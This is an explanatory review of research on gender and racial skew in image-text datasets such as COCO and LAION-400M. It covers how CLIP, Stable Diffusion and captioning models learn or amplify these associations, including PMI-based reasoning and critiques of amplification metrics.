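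The two teams may have measured different sets of people, such as everyone in an image or only the largest person. Other datasets offer little evidence that men appear larger. In Open Images, where annotators looked at each person instead of relying on captions, Meister and colleagues again found that women appeared larger. Garcia and colleagues' hand-labelled web images showed little difference. It is therefore doubtful that men are twice as prominent as women in COCO, or that caption writers skip women because they appear smaller. Measuring the people whom Zhao and colleagues' workers labelled would be a good way to settle the matter.

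Pose may explain why women would appear larger in the images. The poses that Meister and colleagues' classifier rated as most male were small and active, such as jumping or playing a sport, while those it rated as most female were large and still. Photographers usually stand further from a tennis match than from someone posing.

The findings on skin tone do agree. Wang and colleagues found that darker-skinned people appeared smaller and further from the centre of the image. Zhao and colleagues also found them further from the centre, but only slightly. A classifier given only this distance scored 56.6% at predicting skin tone, with a margin of error of about five points.

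### How writers and captioning models describe people in COCO

COCO's caption writers mentioned race about 18 times as often for people who appeared Black (an estimated 0.54% of them) as for people who appeared white (0.03%). Zhao and colleagues estimated these rates by searching the training captions and assuming that the training photographs had the same mix of people as the ones they had labelled. In 27% of cases where a caption called someone white, it also mentioned a person of another race. The captions contained 1,691 instances of profane language, including racial slurs.

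The researchers then tested whether captions differ when the images are similar. They covered the people, paired each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar-looking image of a lighter-skinned person, and kept the most similar 40% of pairs, 876 images in all. With the people covered, a classifier could no longer tell the two groups of images apart.

It could still tell them apart from the human captions, scoring 68.9% based on the captions' overall meaning. Captions for lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive, averaging 0.073 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.059 for darker-skinned people.

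This is weaker evidence of biased caption writing than it seems. The researchers left racial words in the captions when they compared meanings, so the classifier could have used those words. They also covered the people when they matched images, so the people in a matched pair could differ in clothing or activity, and a fair-minded writer would mention those differences too.

Zhao and colleagues then trained three older and three newer captioning models on COCO. They scored how closely each model's captions matched the five human-written captions for each image, using the CIDEr measure multiplied by 100. They also tested how well a classifier could distinguish the matched groups by the presence of 100 common words, none of them racial terms.

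| Model | Overall caption score | Lighter minus darker | Telling groups apart by word choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC (older) | 87.2 | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 65.9% |
| Att2in (older) | 94.2 | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 62.8% |
| DiscCap (older) | 71.1 | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 63.0% |
| Transformer (newer) | 97.2 | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 66.0% |
| AoANet (newer) | 116.2 | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 68.0% |
| Oscar (newer) | 120.0 | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 64.4% |
| Human captions | – | – | 61.8% |

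Four of the six models scored slightly higher on images of lighter-skinned people. Another measure, of whether captions name the right objects and attributes, showed no clear gap for any model. The models may have described both groups about equally accurately but matched the human wording less closely for darker-skinned people.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that bias appeared to be increasing as captioning improved, but the table gives only modest support for this. Att2in, an older model, has almost as large a gap as Oscar, the best of the six. AoANet has a smaller gap than Att2in despite a much higher overall score. The word-choice scores don't rise steadily either.

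The differences in word choice were often trivial. AoANet's captions used "road" more for darker-skinned people and "street" more for lighter-skinned people, although the scenes looked similar. When the researchers compared the captions' overall meaning, the models' captions for the two groups were much harder to tell apart than the human captions. The models' scores were between 52% and 56%.

Racial words almost never carried over from the human captions to the models' captions. Only the Transformer model used racial or cultural terms, with 2 racial and 12 cultural terms across 14 images. For 10 of those images, no human caption contained such a term. For example, the model described a farmers' market as a street scene with a Mexican restaurant. All three newer models produced some offensive language, but no racial slurs.

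Rarity doesn't fully explain why the models left out racial words. "Japanese" appears 69 times in the training captions and never in AoANet's output, while "soaked" appears 61 times in training and 6 times in the output. These counts are low, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### How software labelled LAION-400M

When Girrbach and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M in September 2022, about 9% of its images were no longer available. They ran a person detector on the remaining 375.7 million and set it to accept uncertain detections, because they considered missing people worse than a few false detections. One annotator then checked 200 images and found the detector's results correct in 82.5%. In 10% the detector had marked something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

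The detector was trained on COCO, so it could have learned COCO's skew and missed some groups more often. The researchers tested it on two hand-labelled collections. It detected men and White people slightly more often in one, and women and darker-skinned people slightly more often in the other, so a consistent bias seems unlikely.

The audit of LAION-400M excluded any box around a person with a side shorter than 30 pixels. A 30-by-30 box covers about 1.4% of the dataset's 256-by-256 images. The audit set this limit by shrinking labelled photographs until software's gender labels no longer reliably matched those given by people. This left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million images.

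There were too many people to label by hand, so the researchers trained a classifier to label gender. They first used three vision-language models to label a sample of 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They then selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train the classifier, which was smaller and faster than those models. It was 97% accurate on boxes held back from training, but these were probably easier than average because the three models had agreed on most of them. On the two hand-labelled collections, the classifier matched the human labels 95% and 90% of the time.

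Race was harder to label. The researchers searched the alt text for country names and ethnic terms, took a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group matching its search term. They kept a third of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was 87% accurate on held-out boxes, but it learned "Latino" from people who fit a narrow image of the group and may miss many others.

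Two people then labelled 648 images as a check. They never labelled someone a woman when the gender classifier had labelled that person a man, or the reverse. Its main fault was sometimes guessing from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. On race, the two labellers agreed with the classifier almost as well as with each other (0.638 compared with 0.654).

### Who appears in LAION-400M, and with which words

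About 42% of the people are men and 35% are women. The classifier could not assign a gender to most of the rest. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. Alt text describes a whole image, so from the other images a model can learn to associate every word of the text with a single gender.

The classifier labelled about 28% of the people White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. It gave no racial label to more than half. White people make up more than 55% of those with a racial label, and the true share may be higher, because in testing the classifier put White people in the "unclear" category more often than others.

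The balance also depends on where pictures come from. The alt text mentions China more than any other country, but only 24% of those images show a person, compared with 36% for the United States. Pictures linked to China may more often show products or places.

To measure associations with crime, Girrbach and colleagues searched the alt text for 63 words such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud". They compared each group's share of the matching images with its usual share:

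| Group | Change in share with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Middle Eastern people's share of the images with crime words is about three times their usual share. A given change in share looks larger in relative terms for a small group like this one than for White people, who account for more than half of the labelled images.

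Some of the words are ambiguous. "Battery" is on the list, so an advertisement showing a man with a cordless drill could count. This ambiguity is unlikely to explain the result for men, because nearly all of the 59 words common enough to test separately were associated more with men.

A match can also occur when the person pictured isn't accused of anything. A photograph whose text includes "terrorist" could show a suspect, a victim or a minister giving a speech. The figures measure which people appear alongside text about crime, and a model trained on whole image-text pairs gets no separate label for the part each person played.

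The tone of the text differed in a similar way. The researchers scored it with a program that looks up the emotional weight of each word. Among images whose text was not neutral, the text was negative for 33% of images of men, 21% of images of women and 40% of images of Middle Eastern people. A trained classifier confirmed the difference between men and women.

Although text with images of women was more positive, it also got higher scores from a program for detecting hate speech, and much of the highest-scoring text was sexual. The program was trained specifically to recognise hatred of women and immigrants, which could also have raised the scores.

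Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model describe each of the 200 million people and measured which topics were most typical of each gender and racial group. Sports such as hockey, football and martial arts were more typical of men, and cultural topics were more typical of women. Weapons and the military were typical of Middle Eastern men, while markets and food were typical of Southeast Asian people. The topics typical of White people included general ones such as ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers take as a sign that White people are the default in the collection.

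These topics come from a model's descriptions of the images, so they could reflect how the model tends to describe images as well as what the images show. Some are plainly errors. The Java programming language was a topic for Southeast Asian people because of the island of Java, and "curling" ranked second for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair. The regional topics also partly result from the method, since the researchers used country names to find the classifier's training examples for each racial group.

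### What differs between the collections

Men are about 67% of the people with a gender label in COCO (2.0 men for each woman) and 55% in LAION-400M (1.2 men for each woman). Most of this difference probably comes from the images rather than from how people were labeled. Labels from crowdworkers, trained annotators and captions all give a share of men in COCO between 65% and 69%, and the human check on LAION-400M found no men labeled as women or women labeled as men. COCO's many sports photographs and LAION-400M's many shopping pages would both contribute to the difference.

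Differences in method may still explain some of the gap between COCO and LAION-400M. Conceptual Captions is also scraped from the web, but men were 64% of the gender-labelled people in the sample that Garcia and colleagues labelled by hand. When Girrbach and colleagues ran their software on CC12M, another scraped collection, the gender mix was close to LAION-400M's. Their classifier matched the hand labels on Garcia and colleagues' images 95% of the time, so its errors could shift the share of men by at most about five points. The rest of the difference between Conceptual Captions and CC12M would have to come from the collections themselves or from which people each team included. These audits therefore don't show that scraped collections in general are better balanced than curated ones.

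The figures for skin tone and race are much harder to compare. COCO's 7.5 to 1 compares lighter with darker skin, while LAION-400M's 4 to 1 compares White with Black people and leaves out everyone else. Even if every labelled person in LAION-400M who isn't Black had lighter skin, its ratio of lighter to darker skin would be only about 6 to 1, which suggests that darker-skinned people make up a larger share of LAION-400M than of COCO. But more than half of the people in LAION-400M have no racial label, and if most of them are White, the difference could disappear.

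Both teams measured sentiment with the same word-scoring program, and the gaps look larger in LAION-400M than in COCO. In LAION-400M, the average score was about 0.11 for White people and 0.03 for Middle Eastern people, a gap of about 0.08. The gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people in COCO was 0.014. Part of the difference comes from the methods used. Girrbach and colleagues removed neutral text, which tends to move averages further from zero, and they did not match images by content as Zhao and colleagues had.

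The link with crime comes mostly from a difference between the collections. The news editors and others who wrote LAION-400M's alt text often knew that someone in a photograph was a suspect, while COCO's writers saw only the photograph.

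## How associations in the data become associations in CLIP and Stable Diffusion

A model trained on LAION-400M could learn the dataset's association between men and crime words. The mathematics of CLIP's training predicts how strong the learned association should be. Girrbach and colleagues tested thousands of other words and found that simple counts from the data predict much of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

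### What CLIP's training rewards

CLIP is trained to match texts with images. Given a text and a batch of images, the model scores each image, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training raises the probability of the right image for each text and of the right text for each image. It does this by reducing a quantity called a contrastive loss.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out which scores would do best at such a task. Their own model predicted later parts of a signal, such as a speech recording, from earlier parts, but the argument applies to any kind of pair. The right image comes from the images that go with the text, while the wrong ones come from the collection as a whole. The evidence that an image is the right one is therefore how much more common it is with that text than overall:

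ratio = p(image | text) / p(image)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is the right one is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios for the whole batch. The best score for an image is the logarithm of its ratio, plus any constant, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The logarithm of this ratio is pointwise mutual information (PMI), so:

ideal score = PMI(image, text) + constant

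The result is the same for any batch size. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also holds for CLIP's two-way version of the task.

In the invented surfing collection, PMI was 0.29 for men and −0.69 for women. If a model could detect only gender in an image, its ideal scores for "surfing" would be these values plus the same constant, so images of men would score 0.98 higher than images of women.

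A batch of two images, one of a man and one of a woman, gives the same answer. For the text "surfing", the matching image shows a man 80% of the time, and a non-matching image shows a woman 40% of the time. The chance that the matching image shows a man and the other shows a woman is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The image of the man is therefore the match in 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 73% of such batches. Those are odds of 2.67 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98.

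CLIP scores an image and a text by dividing their cosine similarity by a temperature, which was 1/100 after training, according to *Mind the Gap* (2022). A difference of 0.98 in the score is therefore a difference of less than 0.01 in cosine similarity. Tiny differences between groups in cosine similarity can have a large effect on which label scores highest.

### Why a surplus of men makes no difference in the ideal case

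The gap between men and women depends only on how often each group appears with the word:

gap = ln( share of men's images with the word / share of women's images with the word )

For surfing, the shares are 40/300 (13.3%) for men and 10/200 (5%) for women, and the logarithm of their ratio is again 0.98. If the collection had ten times as many men, with 400 of the 3,000 surfing, PMI would fall from 0.29 to 0.04 for men and from −0.69 to −0.94 for women, but the gap would still be 0.98. Likewise, in the earlier example of 800 men and 200 women, the gap for "cooking" is zero, even though 80% of the cooks are men.

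An ideal CLIP model's comparison of men with women therefore depends on association, not group share. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats men as the default gender, as other researchers have found, because LAION-400M contains more men than women. In an ideal model, that surplus alone would not produce this effect. Either words such as "person" would have to accompany men more often than men's share predicts, or real CLIP models would have to depart from the ideal.

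Group share does matter for an image generator, because an ideal generator reproduces the mix of images that accompanies a text. 80% of its surfers would therefore be men. Trained on the cooking example, it would also generate men 80% of the time, while an ideal CLIP model trained on the same data would link cooking equally with both genders.

### Why real models depart from the ideal

CLIP represents each image or text as a fixed-length list of numbers, typically several hundred. Uesaka and colleagues show that such a list cannot reproduce the full pattern of PMI unless it is longer than the number of distinct things in the data, which is impractical. The model has to compress, so words that appear in similar pictures probably end up with similar scores. Training may also fail to find the best scores the model could represent.

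This compression may reduce performance only modestly in practice. Uesaka and colleagues tried a richer representation that can in principle approximate PMI as closely as desired. When they trained simple classifiers on its output, average accuracy on 13 image-recognition tests rose by one to two percentage points, but they did not measure associations with gender.

In a photograph of someone riding a wave, CLIP can also use the board and the water, which identify the matching caption so well that the surfer's gender adds little. Researchers often test for bias with pictures of faces, which contain no board and rarely had captions about surfing in the training data. Such a test shows an association between men and surfing only if the model has generalised from pictures of surfers to other pictures of men. The formula for the ideal score applies to image-text pairs like those in the training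 data and does not guarantee how a model will generalise beyond them.

Real models may also prefer some labels regardless of the picture. In *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026) found that CLIP-type models often mistake one class for another but rarely make the reverse mistake. They measured these preferences partly with a nearly meaningless image, made by averaging all the training pictures in a benchmark. An unbiased model should have almost no preference between labels for this image.

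Tian and colleagues attribute the preferences to unequal numbers of examples in the original training data. If they are right, headcounts do affect real models. But they base this explanation on earlier studies, and their own tests cover image classification, not comparisons between demographic groups.

The arbitrary constant is less of a problem, because it cancels out in a comparison of men's and women's scores for the same word. It does prevent anyone from reading a single score as PMI, and *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu, 2025) argues against using this kind of loss to estimate mutual information, the average of PMI over all pairs.

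### Comparing LAION-400M with models, word by word

Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, had already found some of CLIP's harmful stereotypes in a large dataset used to train such models. But they looked for examples of biases they had first seen in the model, so their search could not show how closely models follow their data in general.

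Girrbach and colleagues used two word lists. The first contained social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that Guilbeault and colleagues had searched for in Google Images. The second, Hamidieh and colleagues' So-B-IT, contained words that could do harm if a model linked them to a particular group. Dropping rare words and words missing from a dictionary left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

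For each word, the researchers found the images that had the word in their alt text and showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that showed women, which would be 20% in the surfing example.

For CLIP, they compared the word with a set of women's images and a set of men's images:

d = (mean similarity to women's images − mean similarity to men's images) / standard deviation across all the images

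A positive d means the word lies closer to women. The researchers repeated the test with photographs from PHASE, pictures from LAION-400M itself, and CausalFaces, a set of computer-generated faces.

For Stable Diffusion, they used prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and kept only images with exactly one person whom a vision-language model could label as male or female. For each word, they generated images until they had 100 usable ones or had generated 500 in total. They measured the model's bias as the share of women in the usable images.

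On the larger word list, a linear fit explained 71% of the variance in CLIP's bias when the test images came from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with the other two image sets. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the fit explained 64% and 63% of the variance. The fit was weaker for the So-B-IT word list, probably because it includes more adjectives and other general words that often describe things other than people.

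The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The evidence that LAION-400M's skew passes into models word by word is therefore limited to gender.

These results support the prediction that CLIP learns associations, but they can't be used to test the prediction about group share. Within a single collection, the ideal gap for a word is the log odds that its images show a man, minus the same log odds for the whole collection. For surfing, that is ln(80/20) − ln(60/40) = 0.98. The second term is the same for every word, so it moves the line up or down without changing how well the points fit it. Testing whether group share cancels out would require comparing collections with different shares of men and women.

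The formula also implies a curve, because log odds change faster when the share of women is close to 0% or 100%. Girrbach and colleagues found signs of one, but fitting curves explained only one to three percentage points more of the variance.

### How the test could distort the fit

The choice of test pictures may explain part of the difference between 57% and 71%. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (Hausladen and Knott, 2024) used computer-generated faces to vary one feature at a time. Facial expression affected CLIP's scores for social traits more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. If the women in a set of photographs smile more than the men, part of a measured gender difference may come from smiling.

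Pictures of men and women in LAION-400M probably differ in many such ways, including clothing and setting, and the model learned its associations from pictures with these same differences. The high figure of 71% may therefore partly reflect what men and women in the collection wear and where they appear, as well as how their faces look.

Labelling errors could make the fit for Stable Diffusion look better than it is. One of the three models whose labels were used to train the dataset's gender classifier also labelled the generated images. If that model tended to label any blurred footballer as a man, the measured share of men among footballers would be too high in both the dataset and the generated images.

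The two versions of Stable Diffusion are also not independent tests, because version 1.4 continued the training of version 1.1. Girrbach and colleagues had to assume that the versions' training data, which came from LAION-5B, had a similar mix of concepts to LAION-400M. Both versions use a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, so some of their associations could come from the unreleased data that OpenAI used to train CLIP. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that Stable Diffusion models with a CLIP text encoder had learned human-like biases about people's faces.

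### What R-squared leaves out

The percentages above are values of R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line through another explains. A high value means that words with more women in the data also tend to lean more towards women in the model. It doesn't show how far they lean. In this invented example, R-squared is 1 for all three generators:

| | Engineers | Teachers | Nurses |
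|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the data | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Women from generator A | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Women from generator B | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Women from generator C | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Generator A halves the differences between occupations in the share of women, and B doubles them. C preserves the differences but draws 20 percentage points fewer women in every occupation. The generators differ only in the slope and height of the line relating their output to the data. For CLIP, even the slope would not show whether the model exaggerates differences in the data, because the bias score is in standard deviations and the data measure is a percentage.

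R-squared also doesn't establish that associations in a dataset caused a model's bias. LAION-400M's counts predicted the bias of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a different dataset. They would probably predict the bias of many models trained on web images, because the same stereotypes appear across the web.

The case that the data cause the gender associations is stronger for CLIP models trained only on LAION-400M. These models started from random weights, so their associations must come from that dataset, though it is unclear how. A word that seldom appears with a visible person may often appear beside words that do, and the model could pick up a gender association through those words. Girrbach and colleagues did not model such indirect links.

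Some of the unexplained 29% to 43% of the variance for CLIP is noise, so that share doesn't measure indirect links or exaggeration. For a word with 100 usable images, half of them showing women, the standard error of women's share is five percentage points. The same applies to 100 generated images. Better measurement might therefore raise R-squared without any change in the models.

### Models trained on different collections

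If associations come from the training data, models trained on different collections should differ in bias even when their designs are similar. Ghate and colleagues compared 131 CLIP-type models and found that the choice of training collection significantly predicted bias, while the model's design, its number of parameters and the size of the collection did not.

Their score for links with pleasantness has the same form as Girrbach and colleagues' d. Compared with models trained on CC12M, scores were about 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.35 higher for those trained on OpenAI's collection. The largest increase, 0.61, was for models trained on DFN, a collection that a neural network had filtered. The researchers treated a score of 0.2 or more as a meaningful association, so these differences are substantial.

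CC12M's makers replaced people's names with the word "person", which Ghate and colleagues suggest may have reduced bias. That would fit how CLIP learns, since a model can't link a name with a face if the name is missing from the text. But CC12M is also the smallest of the collections. Because a model's collection largely determines how much data it was trained on, the effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of the collection's other features.

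The analysis also pooled tests about people with tests of whether models associate pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. Models that performed better at ordinary image tasks had stronger associations of this harmless kind, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. The gap between CC12M and the other collections could therefore partly reflect how well the models had learned about the world in general.

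In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) made a narrower comparison, between models with the same contrastive loss. They tested a small and a large version of both OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, a family of openly released models. OpenAI's models were trained on its own 400 million image-text pairs, and the OpenCLIP models on either 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION.

The researchers used face portraits from the FairFace dataset and pictures of people in everyday scenes from the PATA dataset. They recorded how often a picture's closest label was a crime word. Their skew measure is the relative difference between two groups' rates, so rates of 12% and 8% give a skew of 0.5. For race, they averaged this measure over all pairs of groups.

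| Model size and training data | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, OpenAI 400M | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| Small, LAION 400M | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| Small, LAION 2B | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| Large, OpenAI 400M | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| Large, LAION 400M | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| Large, LAION 2B | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

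When both models were the same size and trained on 400 million pairs, the LAION model had a larger gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons and a smaller racial skew in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues state the opposite in their abstract, that LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, but their results section agrees with the table on gender.

The effect of model size also depended on the training data. The larger OpenAI model had much less gender skew than the smaller one. Among the LAION models, the larger version had more racial skew in all four comparisons and more gender skew in three. The LAION results fit the view that a bigger model learns more of the associations in its data, but they conflict with Ghate and colleagues' finding that size has no significant effect. Ghate and colleagues mostly measured links with pleasantness, while these comparisons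 measured links with crime words.

These skew figures are unstable because crime labels were rare, covering between 3% and 13% of the pictures. If 1% of one group and 5% of another get the label, the skew is 4, even though the rates differ by only four percentage points. The same model could also score very differently on the two sets of pictures, as the large OpenAI model did on race. Each row describes a single trained model, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

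### Whether a larger crawl strengthens associations

More data would not change the ideal scores if the new pairs had the same associations as the old ones. Al Sahili and colleagues suggest that a larger LAION collection increases bias because majority groups get five times as many training examples. But if the mix stays the same, minority groups also get five times as many, and the majority's surplus does not affect the ideal scores. A larger crawl is more likely to strengthen an association if its contents differ from those of the smaller one, or if the extra data lets the model learn existing associations more accurately.

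In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran hate speech detection software on samples of alt text from LAION-400M and from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, though it was below 1% in both. LAION's team had also lowered the minimum CLIP score from 0.30 to 0.28, which let in images and text that matched less well. Because the collections differ in content as well as size, comparing models trained on them can't isolate the effect of dataset size.

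An earlier audit, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), had reported that models classified people, particularly Black men, in more racist ways with the larger collection. Further tests had more mixed results. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models on standardised portraits of 597 people, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and several animals.

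In the large models, the probability of the label "criminal" was 65% higher for Black men and 69% higher for Latino men after training on LAION-2B than after training on LAION-400M. In the smaller models, it was 20% lower for Black men and 47% lower for Latino men. Across the models, the probability of labelling people as animals fell with more data.

The result for large models rests on only two training runs. Birhane and colleagues had one large model trained on LAION-2B and two trained on LAION-400M, which were snapshots of the same run, one training pass apart. The LAION-2B model had also trained for longer, on about 32 billion examples including repeats, compared with about 13 billion. Any of these differences could have contributed to the increase.

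Al Sahili and colleagues found the same split on FairFace, with the larger LAION collection associated with less racial skew in the small model and more in the large one. Both teams used publicly released OpenCLIP models, probably including some of the same ones, so their agreement is better evidence that the measurements are reliable than that scale has a general effect. On PATA, racial skew was higher with the larger collection in both model sizes. Across the 24 comparisons in Al Sahili and colleagues' results, which also cover negative personality traits, bias was worse with the larger collection in 14 and better in 10, although they write that every bias measure worsened.

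Wolfe and colleagues found that the larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases about faces resembled that of human biases. Ghate and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of dataset size on associations with pleasantness. Both findings could be right, because a model may need a lot of data to learn subtle impressions but much less to learn which things people write about favourably.

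## When a model is more skewed than its data

In the invented surfing collection, men appear in 80% of the surfing images that show a single gender. Suppose a captioning model has to write either "man" or "woman" for surfers who are too far away to make out. If it always writes "man", it will be right 80% of the time. If it writes "man" in a random 80% of cases, it will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The most accurate policy is therefore to name the majority every time, which raises men's share from 80% in the data to 100% in the output.

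Real models can make out the person's gender in many pictures. If gender is clear in half of the 50 surfing images, the model labels those correctly and labels everyone else "man", so it writes "man" for 45 of the 50, or 90%.

A model can be more skewed than its data even if training went well. A captioning model learns a probability for each possible next word. If 80% of the surfers in its training data are men, a well-trained model would give "man" 80% and "woman" 20% for a surfer too distant to make out. If the model always picks the most probable word, it will call every such surfer a man. If it instead drew words at random in those proportions, men's share would stay at 80%. Image generators start from random noise, so they should behave more like a model that draws words at random, which makes amplification in them harder to explain.

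### The first measure of amplification

Early evidence came from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) in *Men Also Like Shopping*. (This is not the Zhao who audited COCO.) The team trained a model to predict the labels in imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the people and things involved in it. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training photographs, but only 16% in the model's predictions for new photographs.

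Their measure starts from a simple share:

bias = images with the activity and this gender / images with the activity and either gender

amplification = bias in the predictions − bias in the training data

Amplification is how much a model's predictions increase the share of whichever gender had more than half of the training images for an activity or object. For cooking, women's share rose from 67% to 84%, or 17 percentage points. Amplification averaged 5.0 points over 212 activities in imSitu and 3.6 points over 66 kinds of object in COCO. Only 46% of the activities and 66% of the objects became more skewed.

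The added skew was largest where the data were already lopsided. For activities in which one gender made up at least 70% of the examples, that gender's share was 7.2 percentage points higher on average in the model's predictions, and for objects it was 8.1 points higher. If a model always guessed the majority gender, the pattern would be reversed, because a 51% majority would gain 49 points and a 90% majority only ten. But models can usually also use visual cues, such as a person's hair or build. Weak cues are enough to decide each case when the genders are nearly balanced, but when one gender dominates, a model predicts the other only if the cues are strong, so the skew can grow more.

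### Captioners that guess from the scene

*Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) examined a captioning model trained on COCO images in which men outnumbered women about three to one. The model named the wrong gender for 34% of the images of women and 4% of the images of men, as one would expect if it often defaulted to the majority gender.

To see what the model was relying on, the researchers blocked out small regions of an image one by one and recorded how much the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The most influential region was on the person in only 43% of images, compared with 21% for a randomly chosen point. When it was elsewhere, it was on an umbrella or a bench more often for women, and on a truck or a pizza more often for men.

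In their best-known result, 40% of the human captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. But these totals include captions with neutral words such as "person", so some of the increase could come from the model correctly writing "man" where people had written "rider".

Burns and colleagues also built a captioner called Equalizer. Its training penalised it for favouring either gender when the person was covered up, and for low confidence in its choice of gender when the person was visible. The error rate for women fell from 34% to 13%, partly because the captioner used no gendered word for 30% of the women, up from 20%.

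### Separating two kinds of error

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found several faults in the 2017 measure, including that it ignores each group's share of the data. Men are about 71% of the people in the COCO data but appear in only 56% of the images with ovens, so ovens are associated with women. The measure considers only the 56% and therefore treats ovens as male. In the model's predictions, men's share of the oven images fell by ten points, which strengthened the association with women, but the measure recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

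Another fault is that it mixes up two errors. A model might see a man and wrongly report a keyboard, or see a keyboard and wrongly report a man. Wang and Russakovsky measure them separately:

group to object = P(model reports the object | group) − P(object | group)

object to group = P(model reports the group | object) − P(group | object)

The metric keeps the sign of the difference if the group and the object appear together more often than chance, meaning their PMI is positive, and reverses it if they appear together less often. A positive result therefore always means a stronger association. The final score is the average over all pairs.

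Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the model's predictions. But the new measure showed that the model predicted keyboards too rarely for men, in 0.20% of their images instead of 0.32%. The problem was in its gender predictions, because its label was "man" for 78% of the images that actually contained a keyboard.

Most of the average amplification in COCO had a similar cause. The 2017 model predicted a man in 75.6% of images, but only 71.2% contained one. Wang and Russakovsky raised the confidence threshold for predicting a man until the two percentages matched, and amplification on the 2017 measure fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Much of the original result therefore came from the model predicting men too often overall. The measure counted this as amplification for nearly every object because it classed most objects as male.

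They also retrained a model on images with the people covered. Object-to-group amplification rose from 2.7 points to 4.9, while group-to-object amplification fell from about zero to slightly below zero. With less of the person visible, the model relied more on the objects to guess gender, which supports the majority-guess explanation. Scores varied noticeably between training runs of the same model, so a small difference between two models may mean little. A later measure, *DPA* (2024), estimates these relationships with a trained predictor but keeps the same two directions.

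### Measuring whole captions

Counting labels works less well for captions, because "cooking" and "making dinner" would count as different activities. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) proposes a measure called LIC that uses the whole sentence.

They hide the gendered words in each caption and train a classifier to guess the person's gender from what remains. "A [hidden] in a white dress holding an umbrella" is easy to guess. The classifier's score is its average confidence, counting wrong guesses as zero. They do this for the model's captions and for the human captions of the same images:

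LIC = score on the model's captions − score on the human captions

Half the images show men and half show women, so a classifier that learned nothing would score 25 out of 100 (right half the time, with 50% confidence). Human captions scored about 39, and captions from nine models scored between 43 and 51. LIC, the difference between the model and human scores, ranged from 3.7 to 11.8, so all nine models appeared to amplify gender bias.

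Equalizer had the worst result, 11.8, compared with 7.2 for the model it was built on. It got gender wrong less often but seems to have chosen more stereotyped words for the rest of the sentence. Wang and Russakovsky had noticed the same thing. In one caption Equalizer changed "man" to "woman", but it also replaced a market and bananas with a red dress and an umbrella.

The finding that every model amplifies bias depends partly on the classifier. With a different language model classifying the captions, the two lowest LIC scores were −0.8 and 0.3, although Equalizer still had the worst score. Model captions are also more repetitive than human ones, which could make them easier to classify. To allow for this, Hirota and colleagues substituted a placeholder for any word in the human captions that the model never used.

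That correction may distort their result for race. All nine models appeared to amplify racial bias too, with LIC between 4.5 and 8.6. But the 2021 audit of COCO found that models' captions for lighter- and darker-skinned people were harder to tell apart by overall meaning than human captions were. Captioning models almost never use racial words, so the placeholder would have replaced most of those words in the human captions and lowered the human score. The audit also matched the images by content, which Hirota and colleagues did not do.

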